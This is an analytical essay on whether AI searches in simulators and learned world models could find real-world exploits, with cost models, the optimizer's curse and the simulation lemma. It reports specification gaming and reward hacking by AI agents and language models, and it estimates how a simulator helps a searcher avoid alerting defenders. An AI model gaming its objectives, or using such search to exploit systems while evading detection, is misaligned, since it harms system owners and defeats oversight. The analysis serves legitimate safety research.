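# Searching for real-world exploits in simulators and learned world models

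## Exploits, the cost of trying them, and what a simulator is

AI systems that learn by trial and error often find loopholes, ways to score well on a task that its designers did not intend. Most of the documented cases come from games and physics simulations, where a computer can cheaply make millions of attempts. It is less clear that the same search would work on a real machine, market or institution, where every attempt takes time, costs money and may do damage. A good enough simulator of the real system might remove that obstacle, since the search could run on the simulator and only its result would need to be tried on the real system.

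In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, for example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of software agents in a simulated yard with walls, ramps and movable boxes (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The seekers gained a point whenever they could see a hider and lost one whenever they could not, and the hiders' score was the reverse. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the yard and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. The software let an agent apply a force to itself whether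 or not it stood on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box under its feet could move itself and the box together. OpenAI wrote in its post about the work that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways nobody intended.

Finding a loophole like this by playing real games would take far longer. The team's standard set-up simulated 132.3 million games in 34 hours, which is more than a thousand a second. If real players needed five minutes a game, 380 million games played one after another would take about 3,600 years. Playing in many yards at once would be faster but more expensive, and someone would have to put the boxes back after each game. Even then, the players would not discover box surfing. That loophole existed only in the software, because a person standing on a crate cannot glide across a yard by pushing on themselves.

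### Terms

The hide-and-seek agents learned by reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes this as repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward is the score, and the search produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Nobody programmed the seekers to ride the box, but after enough games their policy included it.

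The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which a strategy's consequences count. In a hide-and-seek game that lasted 240 steps, players earned no reward during the first 96, when the hiders prepared and the seekers could not move. A hider that locked a box at step 10 therefore got no reward for it until more than 80 steps later. A search with a horizon of 20 steps would not count that reward, so nothing would reinforce locking the box.

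In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned reward by turning the red block upside down.

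An exploit, or loophole, is a way of getting a result that a system's rules, design or defences should have prevented. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) uses "hack" in nearly the same sense and applies it beyond computers. He says companies that route profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to avoid American tax are hacking the tax code, because they follow the rules but defeat their purpose.

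The two ideas overlap, but the difference matters here. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The agent could do this without breaking anything in the game because the score was a bad measure of racing. The box surfers found hiders, as they were rewarded for doing, but used a flaw in the physics to do it. Dharna and colleagues treat these as separate categories with a fuzzy border, while Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification gaming, because they consider the training environment part of a task's specification. The box surfers are the closer parallel to real-world exploits, because someone who wants a hole in a tax code or a computer network can usually say what result they want.

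Newer systems still do this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading language models in eight settings where they could game the specification, and every model did so some of the time. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32% to 170% across four pairs of open-source models.

### The deflationary account and the cost barrier

Two sceptical claims about what such cases mean for the real world are easily confused. The first, the deflationary account, is that AI finds loopholes by mass trial and error, which requires no understanding of the system being exploited. The second, the cost barrier, is that such trial and error is too slow, expensive or dangerous to carry out in the real world.

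Nobody seems to have published the full deflationary account. Readers have to assemble it from several writers who each supply a part, and some of those writers would reject the other parts.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, discusses a DeepMind system that learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The system learned to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and clear bricks quickly. A popular video credited it with realising that tunnelling was the best technique. Marcus disputed that the system understood this, arguing that it had learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios". He pointed to tests in which a later, more efficient system failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

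*ToyBox* (2018) tested trained agents on boards where a tunnel was complete except for one brick, to see whether they would aim at that brick. The agents hit the ball to the same predictable places whatever the board looked like. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) offers two readings of the tunnel. Either the agent plans many steps ahead, or the only intelligence lies in the design of the training, which rewards patience. To support the second reading, the paper reports that after long training the agent no longer pressed the button that puts a new ball into play, although it had learned to do so early on.

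These are good tests, but they used fairly small networks that learned a single game from scratch. The same conclusion may not hold for models trained on much of the internet.

The trial-and-error part is easier to find in print. Dharna and colleagues write that reinforcement learning algorithms do not differentiate between playing a simulation and exploiting quirks of the software around it; the algorithm keeps whatever raises the reward. Yet they also present their cases as evidence of creativity, which a deflationist would not. Schneier is also hard to classify. He writes that AIs stumble on solutions, that they have no concept of cheating, and that neural networks do a kind of "sophisticated statistical parroting". But in the same essay he says that hackers of any kind are only as good as their understanding of the system they attack, and that AIs get this understanding from data.

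The deflationary account and the cost barrier are logically independent, but the barrier is much stronger if the account is true. A blind search needs an enormous number of trials, so whether it is feasible depends on the resources each trial takes. A searcher that understood its target might need only ten trials and could run them all in reality. A simulator can make each trial take few resources, even if the search remains blind. So a person can accept the deflationary account in full and still conclude that AI systems will find real exploits, provided that somebody can build the simulator.

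### The cost barrier in its published forms

Schneier argues that before an AI can begin to hack a system, someone has to formalise the rules of the environment so that a computer can process them, set a goal, and provide feedback on how well the AI is doing. Go meets these conditions easily. Tax law meets them in part, because much of it consists of formulas, but some of its wording is ambiguous and hard to turn into code. Most human systems meet them less well than tax law does.

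Schneier's example is the player who first curved the blade of a hockey stick, which made shots faster and more accurate in a way the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen. To find this hack, an AI would need to understand the players' physiology and the aerodynamics of the stick and puck as well as the rules. Schneier called this possible in principle but "still science fiction". He expected the first AI-generated hacks in finance, where people design the rules to be computable. He thought it would be a long time before AIs could model how people behave, alone and in groups, well enough to find new hacks of a legislature. In the meantime, he considered ambiguity a defence.

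This argument is about whether anyone can build the simulator, and only indirectly about the cost of real trials. It also applies very unevenly. Software is already formal, and a searcher can often run a copy of it.

The security researcher Heelan wrote *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) after watching language-model agents write working exploits for a real, though fairly small, program. He thinks such work scales with spending when the agent can search offline and has a fast, accurate, automatic check on whether it has succeeded. Other parts of an intrusion don't meet these conditions. An agent finding its way through somebody else's live network must do part of its search there, and one wrong action can expose it and end the operation. The main penalty for a mistake is therefore the loss of any further trials. Heelan does not regard this barrier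 as permanent. He compares the task to keeping a company's production systems running, where a wrong command can also be final, and says that if AI agents come to do that job, they can probably do much of the work of network intrusion too.

The most general version comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly while progress stays slow in consequential applications that are hard to simulate and where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next improvement. That loop took more than two decades,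 because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan writes more bluntly in a set of slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now needs to learn by doing. He and Kapoor see hard limits where the knowledge concerns people or organisations, as in drug testing or economic policy, because experiments can do social harm and societies probably will not let developers scale them up rapidly. They also mention the boat race, and think that agents that pursue a single objective in that way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world.

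Some of this does not carry over from useful products to exploits. A car company needs a policy that almost never fails, and it pays for its crashes. A person looking for a loophole may need it to work only once, and may not care who is harmed by the failed attempts. Limits that societies place on experiments restrain only the people who respect them. The central point does carry over. If nobody can simulate the target, every trial has the full expense and risk of a real attempt, and others can notice it. But this depends heavily on the qualification "cannot easily be simulated". Neither Schneier nor Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the barrier would remain if a faithful simulator existed, so it matters a good deal which targets have one.

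### DeepMind's reply about simulator bugs

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues responded to another reason for dismissing cases like box surfing, that the real world has no simulator bugs. Their example was a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They agreed that such cases look amusing and irrelevant at first, but argued that the underlying problem was the designer's false assumption about how the environment worked rather than the bug itself, and that the agent had exploited this assumption. They called this a failure of abstraction.

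Real systems rest on similar assumptions. Someone who sets an AI to optimise city traffic may assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, or more likely never think about it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a real-world agent has opportunities that an agent in a sealed simulation lacks, because it can influence the objective itself. A navigation service could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

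This is a sound answer to the claim that real systems contain nothing to exploit, but it doesn't address how hard it is to find exploits by trial and error in the real world. The article's traffic example assumes a "sufficiently clever agent" and doesn't estimate how many failed attempts that agent would make on real roads before finding the exploit.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to make a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz wave without capacitors. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate designs, to configure real circuits on a board of programmable switches. One high-scoring circuit was a radio receiver. It used the tracks of the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers, which happened to be steady enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a good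 score. A simulation of the circuit alone would not have included those computers, so a search inside it would have missed this exploit. Trying exploits on real targets is sometimes hard, but here each trial only required setting some switches and taking a short measurement. Schneier gives a household example, in which a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors and it learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

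### What counts as a simulator

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such models, begins with the loop that a simulator must reproduce. An agent takes an action, which changes the state of the world (the complete description of what is there and what it is doing). The agent never sees the whole state, only observations of it, which it uses to choose its next action. In the broad sense relevant to exploit search, a simulator is anything that can take the real system's place in this loop and return what happens after an action.

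World Labs uses "simulator" more narrowly, for models that output the state itself, and contrasts these with renderers, which output pictures that look right to people. A generated city may look flawless from the air but fail when someone tries to drive through it. A search for exploits depends on whether the model gets consequences right, so realistic pictures don't help it.

Three kinds of simulator differ in how people make them:

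- An exact copy is a second instance of the target, such as a program that the searcher installs on a private machine.
- A hand-built simulator is software in which engineers have written down the rules they think the target follows, like the physics engine behind the hide-and-seek games.
- A learned world model is a neural network that has picked up from data how to predict what follows from a state and an action.

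Suppose, then, that someone claims an AI system has found a real exploit by searching in a simulator, or soon could. A judge of that claim needs answers to these questions:

- How many trials does the search need, and what would that many cost on the real system?
- Which kind of simulator does the searcher have, and what did it take to build?
- Is the simulator right about the particular part of the target where the loophole lies, for as many steps as the strategy runs?
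- Has anyone tried the strategy on the real system, and if not, what happens when the first attempt fails?
- Would success show that the AI understood the target, or only that it made enough attempts?

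## Pricing a search with and without a simulator

How much a simulator lowers the cost barrier is partly a matter of arithmetic, and a simple model is enough to show which quantities matter. The model below is an illustration with invented round numbers and does not estimate the cost of any actual search. It assumes a searcher who draws candidate strategies at random, as the deflationary account supposes, and it uses six quantities:

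- p is the share of candidate strategies that really work.
- s is the chance that the simulator shows a working strategy as working.
- q is the chance that the simulator shows a useless strategy as working.
- m is the cost of a simulated trial.
- r is the cost of a real trial.
- B is the cost of building the simulator.

If a fraction p of strategies work and each real trial costs r, a searcher without a simulator needs 1/p trials on average to find an exploit, for an average cost of r/p. With one working strategy in a million and $100 per trial, that comes to $100 million.

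With a simulator, the searcher tries every candidate there first and takes only those that pass to the real system. A candidate can pass because it works and looks as if it works, which has probability ps, or because it is useless and looks as if it works, which has probability (1 − p)q. Each candidate therefore costs m for the simulated trial plus, on average, r(ps + (1 − p)q) for real ones. Only a share ps of candidates ends in an exploit, so the searcher goes through 1/(ps) candidates for each exploit. Multiplying the cost per candidate by that number and adding B gives:

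cost of an exploit = B + m/(ps) + r(ps + (1 − p)q)/(ps)

Suppose a simulated trial costs a tenth of a cent and half of the working strategies pass in the simulator. The searcher then needs 2 million simulated trials, which cost $2,000. If q is 0.0001, about 200 useless strategies pass along with one working one, and trying all 201 for real costs $20,100. The total is $22,100 plus B. If q is 0.01, about 20,000 useless strategies pass, and the total is about $2 million plus B.

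| Search | Real trials per exploit | Cost per exploit | Chance that a given real trial works |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality only | 1,000,000 | $100 million | 0.0001% |
| Simulator, q = 0.01 | 20,001 | $2 million + B | 0.005% |
| Simulator, q = 0.0001 | 201 | $22,100 + B | 0.5% |
| Simulator, q = 0 | 1 | $2,100 + B | 100% |

With q at 0.0001, the searcher could spend nearly $100 million on the simulator and still find the first exploit for less than it would cost without one. If later searches use the same simulator, its cost is spread across all of them.

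Leaving B aside, a simulator saves money whenever s − q is greater than roughly m/r. In the example, m/r is only 0.00001, so even a fairly poor simulator can save money. *DrugGym*, a simulated testbed for the economics of drug discovery, illustrates how much an imperfect filter can help. With a budget of 200 molecules to make and test, 7% of programmes succeeded without a predictive model, and 73% succeeded when a model with substantial random error scored 20 molecules for every one made.

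Once the simulator is cheap to run, accuracy matters more than speed. Cutting the cost of each simulated trial tenfold would save $1,800 of the $22,100, while cutting the rate of false passes tenfold would save $18,000. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found a similar result in a model of drug research, where cheap laboratory tests are used to predict a drug's effect on patients. When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation between test and clinical outcome by 0.1 often helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, extra screening barely helped. Scannell and Bosley suggest that a decline in the quality of such tests helps explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as the tools became far faster.

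### Spurious and missed loopholes

A spurious loophole wastes one real trial. The strategy fails, and the searcher rules it out and continues, so a higher q makes the search more expensive but doesn't stop it. If most false passes come from one bug in the simulator, a few failures may be enough to find and fix it. In that case the formula overstates the cost, because it adds $100 for every false pass.

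Missed loopholes don't get corrected in this way, because nobody tries a strategy on the real system after it has failed in the simulator. The cost of the search grows without limit as s approaches 0. At s = 0 the search never ends, and even at s = 0.0005 it costs about $22 million.

An average value of s can also be misleading. A value of 0.5 might mean that every working strategy has an even chance of passing, or that the simulator contains half of the target's loopholes and lacks the other half. In the second case, a search of a target with only one loophole has an even chance of never succeeding. The searcher can't easily find out which case applies. Under the example's assumptions, a search of 10 million candidates has only a 0.7% chance of finding no exploit. A searcher who finds none has spent about $110,000 and has good reason to doubt the assumptions, but can't tell whether the target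 is secure or the simulator lacks its loopholes.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a search with the same structure, in which a language model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. They consider wrongly rejected programs the smaller problem because the model can keep writing until a correct one passes. They concede that a checker might reject every correct solution, but think it is unclear whether this happens in practice. This can happen with simulators of physical systems, as Bird and Layzell's radio circuit suggests.

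Some cost models treat a miss as a fixed loss. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* uses such a model for Eve, an automated system that screens drug compounds. The model subtracts the cost of missed hits and the cost of running the search from the savings on tests that Eve can skip. A fixed loss is reasonable for a library with many hits, but it suits exploit search less well because the missed loophole may be the only one.

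A second simulator helps against false passes if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose both have s = 0.5 and q = 0.0001, with independent errors. A working strategy then passes both a quarter of the time and a useless one passes both once in 100 million tries, which lowers the cost to about $4,100 plus the price of two simulators. If they make identical errors, the cost stays at $22,100 and the money spent on the second simulator is wasted. Independent errors are hard to get. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined eight language models that judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight. Two simulators that rest on the same textbook or the same data may well share mistakes too.

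### Why harder search can find more spurious winners

In the model above, 200 out of every 201 strategies that pass are spurious. Running more trials produces more passes but doesn't change that proportion. Iyengar derives the equivalent fraction, the share of accepted answers that are correct, as a ceiling on the success rate of language models that submit a random answer from those a checker accepts. With more attempts, the success rate rises towards this ceiling and then levels off.

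Searchers usually try passing strategies in order of their simulator scores, highest first, rather than at random. This ranking introduces a bias that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for business decisions. If three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. A person who picks that option will therefore expect 0.85 on average but get zero. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for 30 options. For a million options, the figure is nearly 5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest favours options whose value was overestimated.

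The disappointment shrinks if the options differ in true value, but more slowly than the original article indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after a reader found a mistake. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the idea to policies trained in simulators, and shows that training overestimates how well a policy will perform even when the errors in the simulator's parameters average to zero.

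The winner's curse can occur even with a single option, if people act only on favourable results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by some amount, measured with a random error of the same typical size. The errors cancel over all measurements, but those that make the change look like an improvement overstate its effect, on average, by about one and a half times the true harm.

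*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) gives an example from docking, in which software scores how well molecules fit a protein so that chemists can decide which ones to make. If one molecule in 100,000 gets a top score only because of a flaw in the scoring, a library of a million molecules contains 10 of these, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If the laboratory can test only the 100 highest scorers, these molecules take 10 of the places with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one. Something close to this happened when the researchers docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor. The software had scored the wrong chemical form of more than 98% of the top 100 molecules.

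Exploit search seems especially prone to this problem. A real flaw in a payment system can yield no more than the accounts hold, but a bug in a simulated payment system might create unlimited money. A search that ranks strategies by profit would then put those that use the bug first.

Searching harder does not always lower the quality of the winners. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared docking screens of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules against the same enzyme. The larger screen had twice the hit rate in laboratory tests, and molecules with better scores were more likely to work. The comparison is uneven because the chemists tested 44 molecules from the smaller screen and 1,521 from the larger. The outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring candidates are genuine or spurious, and Iyengar found examples of both. On the mathematics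 problems, taking the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% correct, against about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43%, which was worse than a single verdict from one judge.

A pass is also less reliable on harder tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes became more common as the number of attempts rose. The model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks were hard, and a program that passed on those was more likely to be wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that false positives are more common on harder benchmarks and that extra sampling doesn't eliminate them. In the cost model, lowering p has the same effect. With s = 0.5 and q = 0.0001, a strategy that passes is genuine 83% of the time if one in a thousand works, but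 only 0.5% of the time if one in a million does. A simulator's good record on easy targets is therefore weak evidence that its passes on hard targets are genuine.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior beliefs. In the example, passing the simulator multiplies the odds that a strategy works by s/q, or 5,000. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of one in a million to only about one in 200. Lyu and colleagues' cruder remedy is to test candidates from further down the ranking as well as from the top. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of chosen molecules that were flawed from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

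### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single number for B, which doesn't show how the money is spent. Building a learned world model requires data about the real system, collected at real-world prices. If each observation cost as much as a trial, a million observations would cost $100 million, and the searcher might as well have searched the real system directly.

Many observations cost much less than that. Logs, video and price records often exist already, and some learned models need far less data than direct trial and error would. But existing records mostly show ordinary behavior, while loopholes tend to involve rare actions, so a model trained on such records may have a low s for those actions. To raise it, the searcher may have to try strange actions on the real system, each of which costs r.

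Real trials can also alert a defender, who may then shut the searcher out or close the loophole. Suppose 1% of failed trials alert the defender. With q at 0.0001, there are 200 failures for every exploit and the defender notices two of them, so the searcher has a one in three chance of finding an exploit before being noticed. The chance falls to about one in 200 with q at 0.01, and to about one in 10,000 for a search conducted entirely in reality. A good simulator can therefore make a search possible against a watchful defender when spending more money on real trials would not.

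Failed trials may also do harm. If each one causes $10,000 of damage, the 200 failures add $2 million to a search that otherwise costs $22,100. Searchers who don't pay for the damage will ignore it and make more attempts than they would if they had to pay. Averages are of little use when a single failure could destroy the target or kill people, since no later success makes up for it.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how a penalty for accepting faulty programs changes the best number of attempts. Their models wrote up to 200 programs for each task and stopped at the first one that passed the tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and the penalty for a faulty program that passed was a set number of points. With a penalty of 4 points, all four models did best with a limit of five attempts or fewer, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computing. With a high enough penalty, the best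 number of attempts was zero.

### When only one real attempt is possible

If the defender reacts to every failure, or the opportunity comes only once, the average cost of an exploit is no longer the right figure. What counts is the chance that the single attempt works:

chance of success = ps/(ps + (1 − p)q)

With q at 0.0001, the real attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. The searcher needs about 10,000 simulated trials, or $10, to find a strategy that passes, and then spends $100 on the real attempt. Dividing the $110 by the chance of success gives an expected cost of $22,100 again, but a searcher limited to one real attempt can't make the 200 or so others that this average assumes. More simulated trials of the same kind won't improve the odds. For an even chance of success, q would have to fall to one in 2 million.

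Iyengar shows that a model can be much better at generating a correct answer than at selecting it. A small language model attempted 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each, and at least one attempt was correct for 98% of them. When a majority vote selected one answer per problem, about 43% were correct.

A searcher with only one real attempt should also worry more about strategies that work only in the simulator than about missed loopholes. Suppose a stricter simulated test lowers s from 0.5 to 0.05 and q from 0.0001 to one in 10 million. The test then rejects 19 out of 20 working strategies, and the simulated trials cost about $6,700 instead of $10, but the chance that the real attempt works rises from 0.5% to one in three. The searcher can miss most of the loopholes as long as the simulator still reproduces at least one, because running more cheap trials makes up for the misses.

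A strict filter can lower the success rate when there are few candidates. In tests of AI agents that repair software, Iyengar found that a single proposed repair solved the problem 32.5% of the time. Discarding repairs that a checker rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good repairs and there were no others to use instead. The method did best with no filter for one candidate, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

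Whether a single attempt is worth making depends on how much the searcher would lose by failing. Ignoring the resources the attempt uses, the gain from success must be more than 200 times the loss from failure if the chance of success is one in 201, but only more than twice the loss if the chance is one in three. Someone who loses little by failing may accept a low chance of success, especially if there are many similar targets. A searcher who can make one attempt on each of 201 targets should expect about one success, unless the first failure alerts the other targets.

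## How faithful the simulator has to be

The effort a search takes depends heavily on how often the simulator passes strategies that work in the target and how often it passes strategies that don't. Both rates depend on how closely the simulator matches the target. Developers usually measure this match by averaging how well the simulator predicts the next event across many situations. A searcher learns little from that average, because the success of a search for loopholes can depend on a single prediction.

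### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a simulated online shop has 1,000 rules, each giving the result of one action in one situation, and 999 of them match the real shop. The simulator correctly reproduces a $5 loophole in the real shop, where a voucher that should work once works twice. The one wrong rule pays a second $40 refund on the same order, which the real shop would refuse. A search that ranks strategies by profit will put the double refund first, although it earns nothing in the real shop. Another simulator, also 99.9% accurate, might have the refund rule right and the voucher rule wrong, and the search would then find no loophole at all.

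A model can also get every probability wrong and still rank strategies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, includes a system with three states, one of which gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there. One action tends to lead towards that state and the other away from it. The crude model of this system averages each true probability with pure chance, giving chance a weight of 30%. For example, the better action keeps the system in the rewarded state 70% of the time in the real system but 59% of the time in the model. All 18 probabilities in the model are wrong. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, always taking the better action yields a total reward of about 5.7 in the real system and 4.8 in the model. Always taking the worse action yields about 1.2 in the real system and 1.9 in the model.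 The model also correctly ranks policies that mix the two actions in the same proportion in every state.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) write in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

Experiments support this. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal, and used each model to choose actions. A model's accuracy over the whole range of possible situations had no clear relation to the reward earned. The relation was stronger when they measured accuracy only in situations that an expert controller reaches. They then deliberately damaged one good model of the cart by adjusting its last layer, about 1% of its parameters.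 The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's measured accuracy improved slightly.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a more recent learned model on a navigation task. The version that was most accurate one step ahead was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. A survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), likewise warns that a planner can choose the wrong action even when the usual accuracy figures look acceptable.

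Accuracy can also fall in the places a search explores. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested neural networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best of them, trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but a map reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. The paper concluded that the network had not learned a coherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of such a network and found that this conclusion was wrong, because the network had an accurate internal map but sometimes lost track of its position.

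The problems occurred mostly on rides that had already gone on for a long time and were still far from their destination. These situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations, where the network made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. In another test, a program forced the network to take the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time for much of the ride, and it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. An exploit search is more like this last test than like ordinary driving because it involves rare actions.

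### The simulation lemma

According to the simulation lemma, if a simulator's rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the real ones, any strategy earns nearly the same total reward in the simulator as in reality over a given number of steps. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved this in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for systems in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, later found the exact worst-case gap between the two totals.

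Their argument starts the simulator and the real system in the same state and runs the same strategy in both. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. After one step, at least 1 − δ of the probability is in the same place in both systems. At the next step, at least 1 − δ of that remains in agreement, and so on, so at least (1 − δ)^t still agrees after t steps. For the part that no longer agrees, the worst case is that the strategy earns the full reward in one system and nothing in the other. If the simulator has the rewards right and they lie between 0 and 1 per step, this gives:

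largest error over H steps = H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H)/δ

With δ at 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Steps | Share still in agreement, at least | Largest possible error in the total | Same error under the older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 900 | 4,995 |

The older bound is too large in the last row, because no strategy can earn more than 1,000 in 1,000 steps. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof counts another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced.

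When errors are small, both versions grow with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon quadruples the possible error. A mistake at the first step can spoil every later reward, and a mistake at the second step can spoil all but one of them. Together these add up to roughly δH²/2. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for another kind of learned model, and shows that errors in predicting the reward itself grow only linearly with the horizon.

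Many exploits are rewarded only once, at the end. These are easier to simulate because the maximum error in the simulator's estimate of the chance of success at first grows in proportion to the number of steps, rather than its square. At least (1 − δ)^t of the probability still agrees between the simulator and the real system after t steps, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. If δ is 1%, that is about 5 percentage points for a five-step strategy and 63 for a hundred-step one.

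The lemma treats any wrong next state as completely wrong, however small the difference. This is too strict for quantities such as position and speed, where the effect of an error depends on how much the system magnifies small differences. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prediction errors can grow roughly as L^H over H steps, where L is the factor by which one step can enlarge a difference. If differences double at each step, an error of one part in a million becomes about as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps. If they halve, the accumulated error never exceeds twice the error of a single step. This is why a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is easier to predict than one balanced on the rim.

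A learned model's prediction error can grow slowly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) ran a learned model forward for 75 steps and compared its predictions with recordings. The model's error was 7% of the error from assuming that nothing moved after 5 steps, and 19% after 75 steps. The actions came from the recordings, though, so the test did not measure the model's accuracy on strategies that a search picks because they score well in the model.

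### What a simulator can leave out

The simulation lemma also has an exact form, which shows where errors matter. Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, a University of Washington course, gives a version that comes to this when the simulator has the rewards right:

real value − simulated value = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Here P holds the real transition probabilities under the strategy and P̂ holds the simulator's. V is the real value of being in each state, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the three-state example. The term (I − γP̂)⁻¹ gives how often the strategy visits each state in the simulator, with later visits counting for less. The term (P − P̂)V is the simulator's error in predicting the next state, weighted by how much the possible next states differ in value. An error in a state has no effect if the strategy never reaches that state in the simulator, or if the right and wrong next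 states have the same value.

The shop simulator, for example, doesn't have to predict which warehouse sends a parcel if the choice doesn't affect the results of any strategy the searcher is considering. It could get the warehouse wrong every time and still rank those strategies correctly.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a standard for models. The standard is based on the Bellman update, a basic calculation in reinforcement learning that adds the reward for the next step to the discounted average value of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions (ways of assigning a value to each state) if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy with a value function. A model can leave out anything that doesn't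 affect these updates. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), gives a practical reason for this approach, which is that methods that ignore a model's intended use may model irrelevant aspects of the environment.

Exploit search is difficult here because the searcher doesn't know in advance which details are irrelevant. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model is left. If a system offers two actions in each state, just two policies are enough to represent all policies, provided that between them they try both actions in every state. The set of value functions must also be broad.

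A simulator that is value equivalent for ordinary customers may therefore fail for unusual ones. It can leave out which warehouse sent an item, because that makes no difference to customers who return goods in the normal way. But a searcher might try returning the item to a different warehouse, and if the real shop handles that badly, the simulator will miss the loophole. Designers are also least likely to have checked the parts of a system that don't matter in ordinary use.

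### Why some reversals are unavoidable

The simulation lemma limits the error in each strategy's estimated value, but a search depends on how the simulator ranks strategies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies the ranking directly. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A earns more than B in the real system and B earns more than A in the model. (The word refers here to errors in the model, and has nothing to do with loopholes in the target.)

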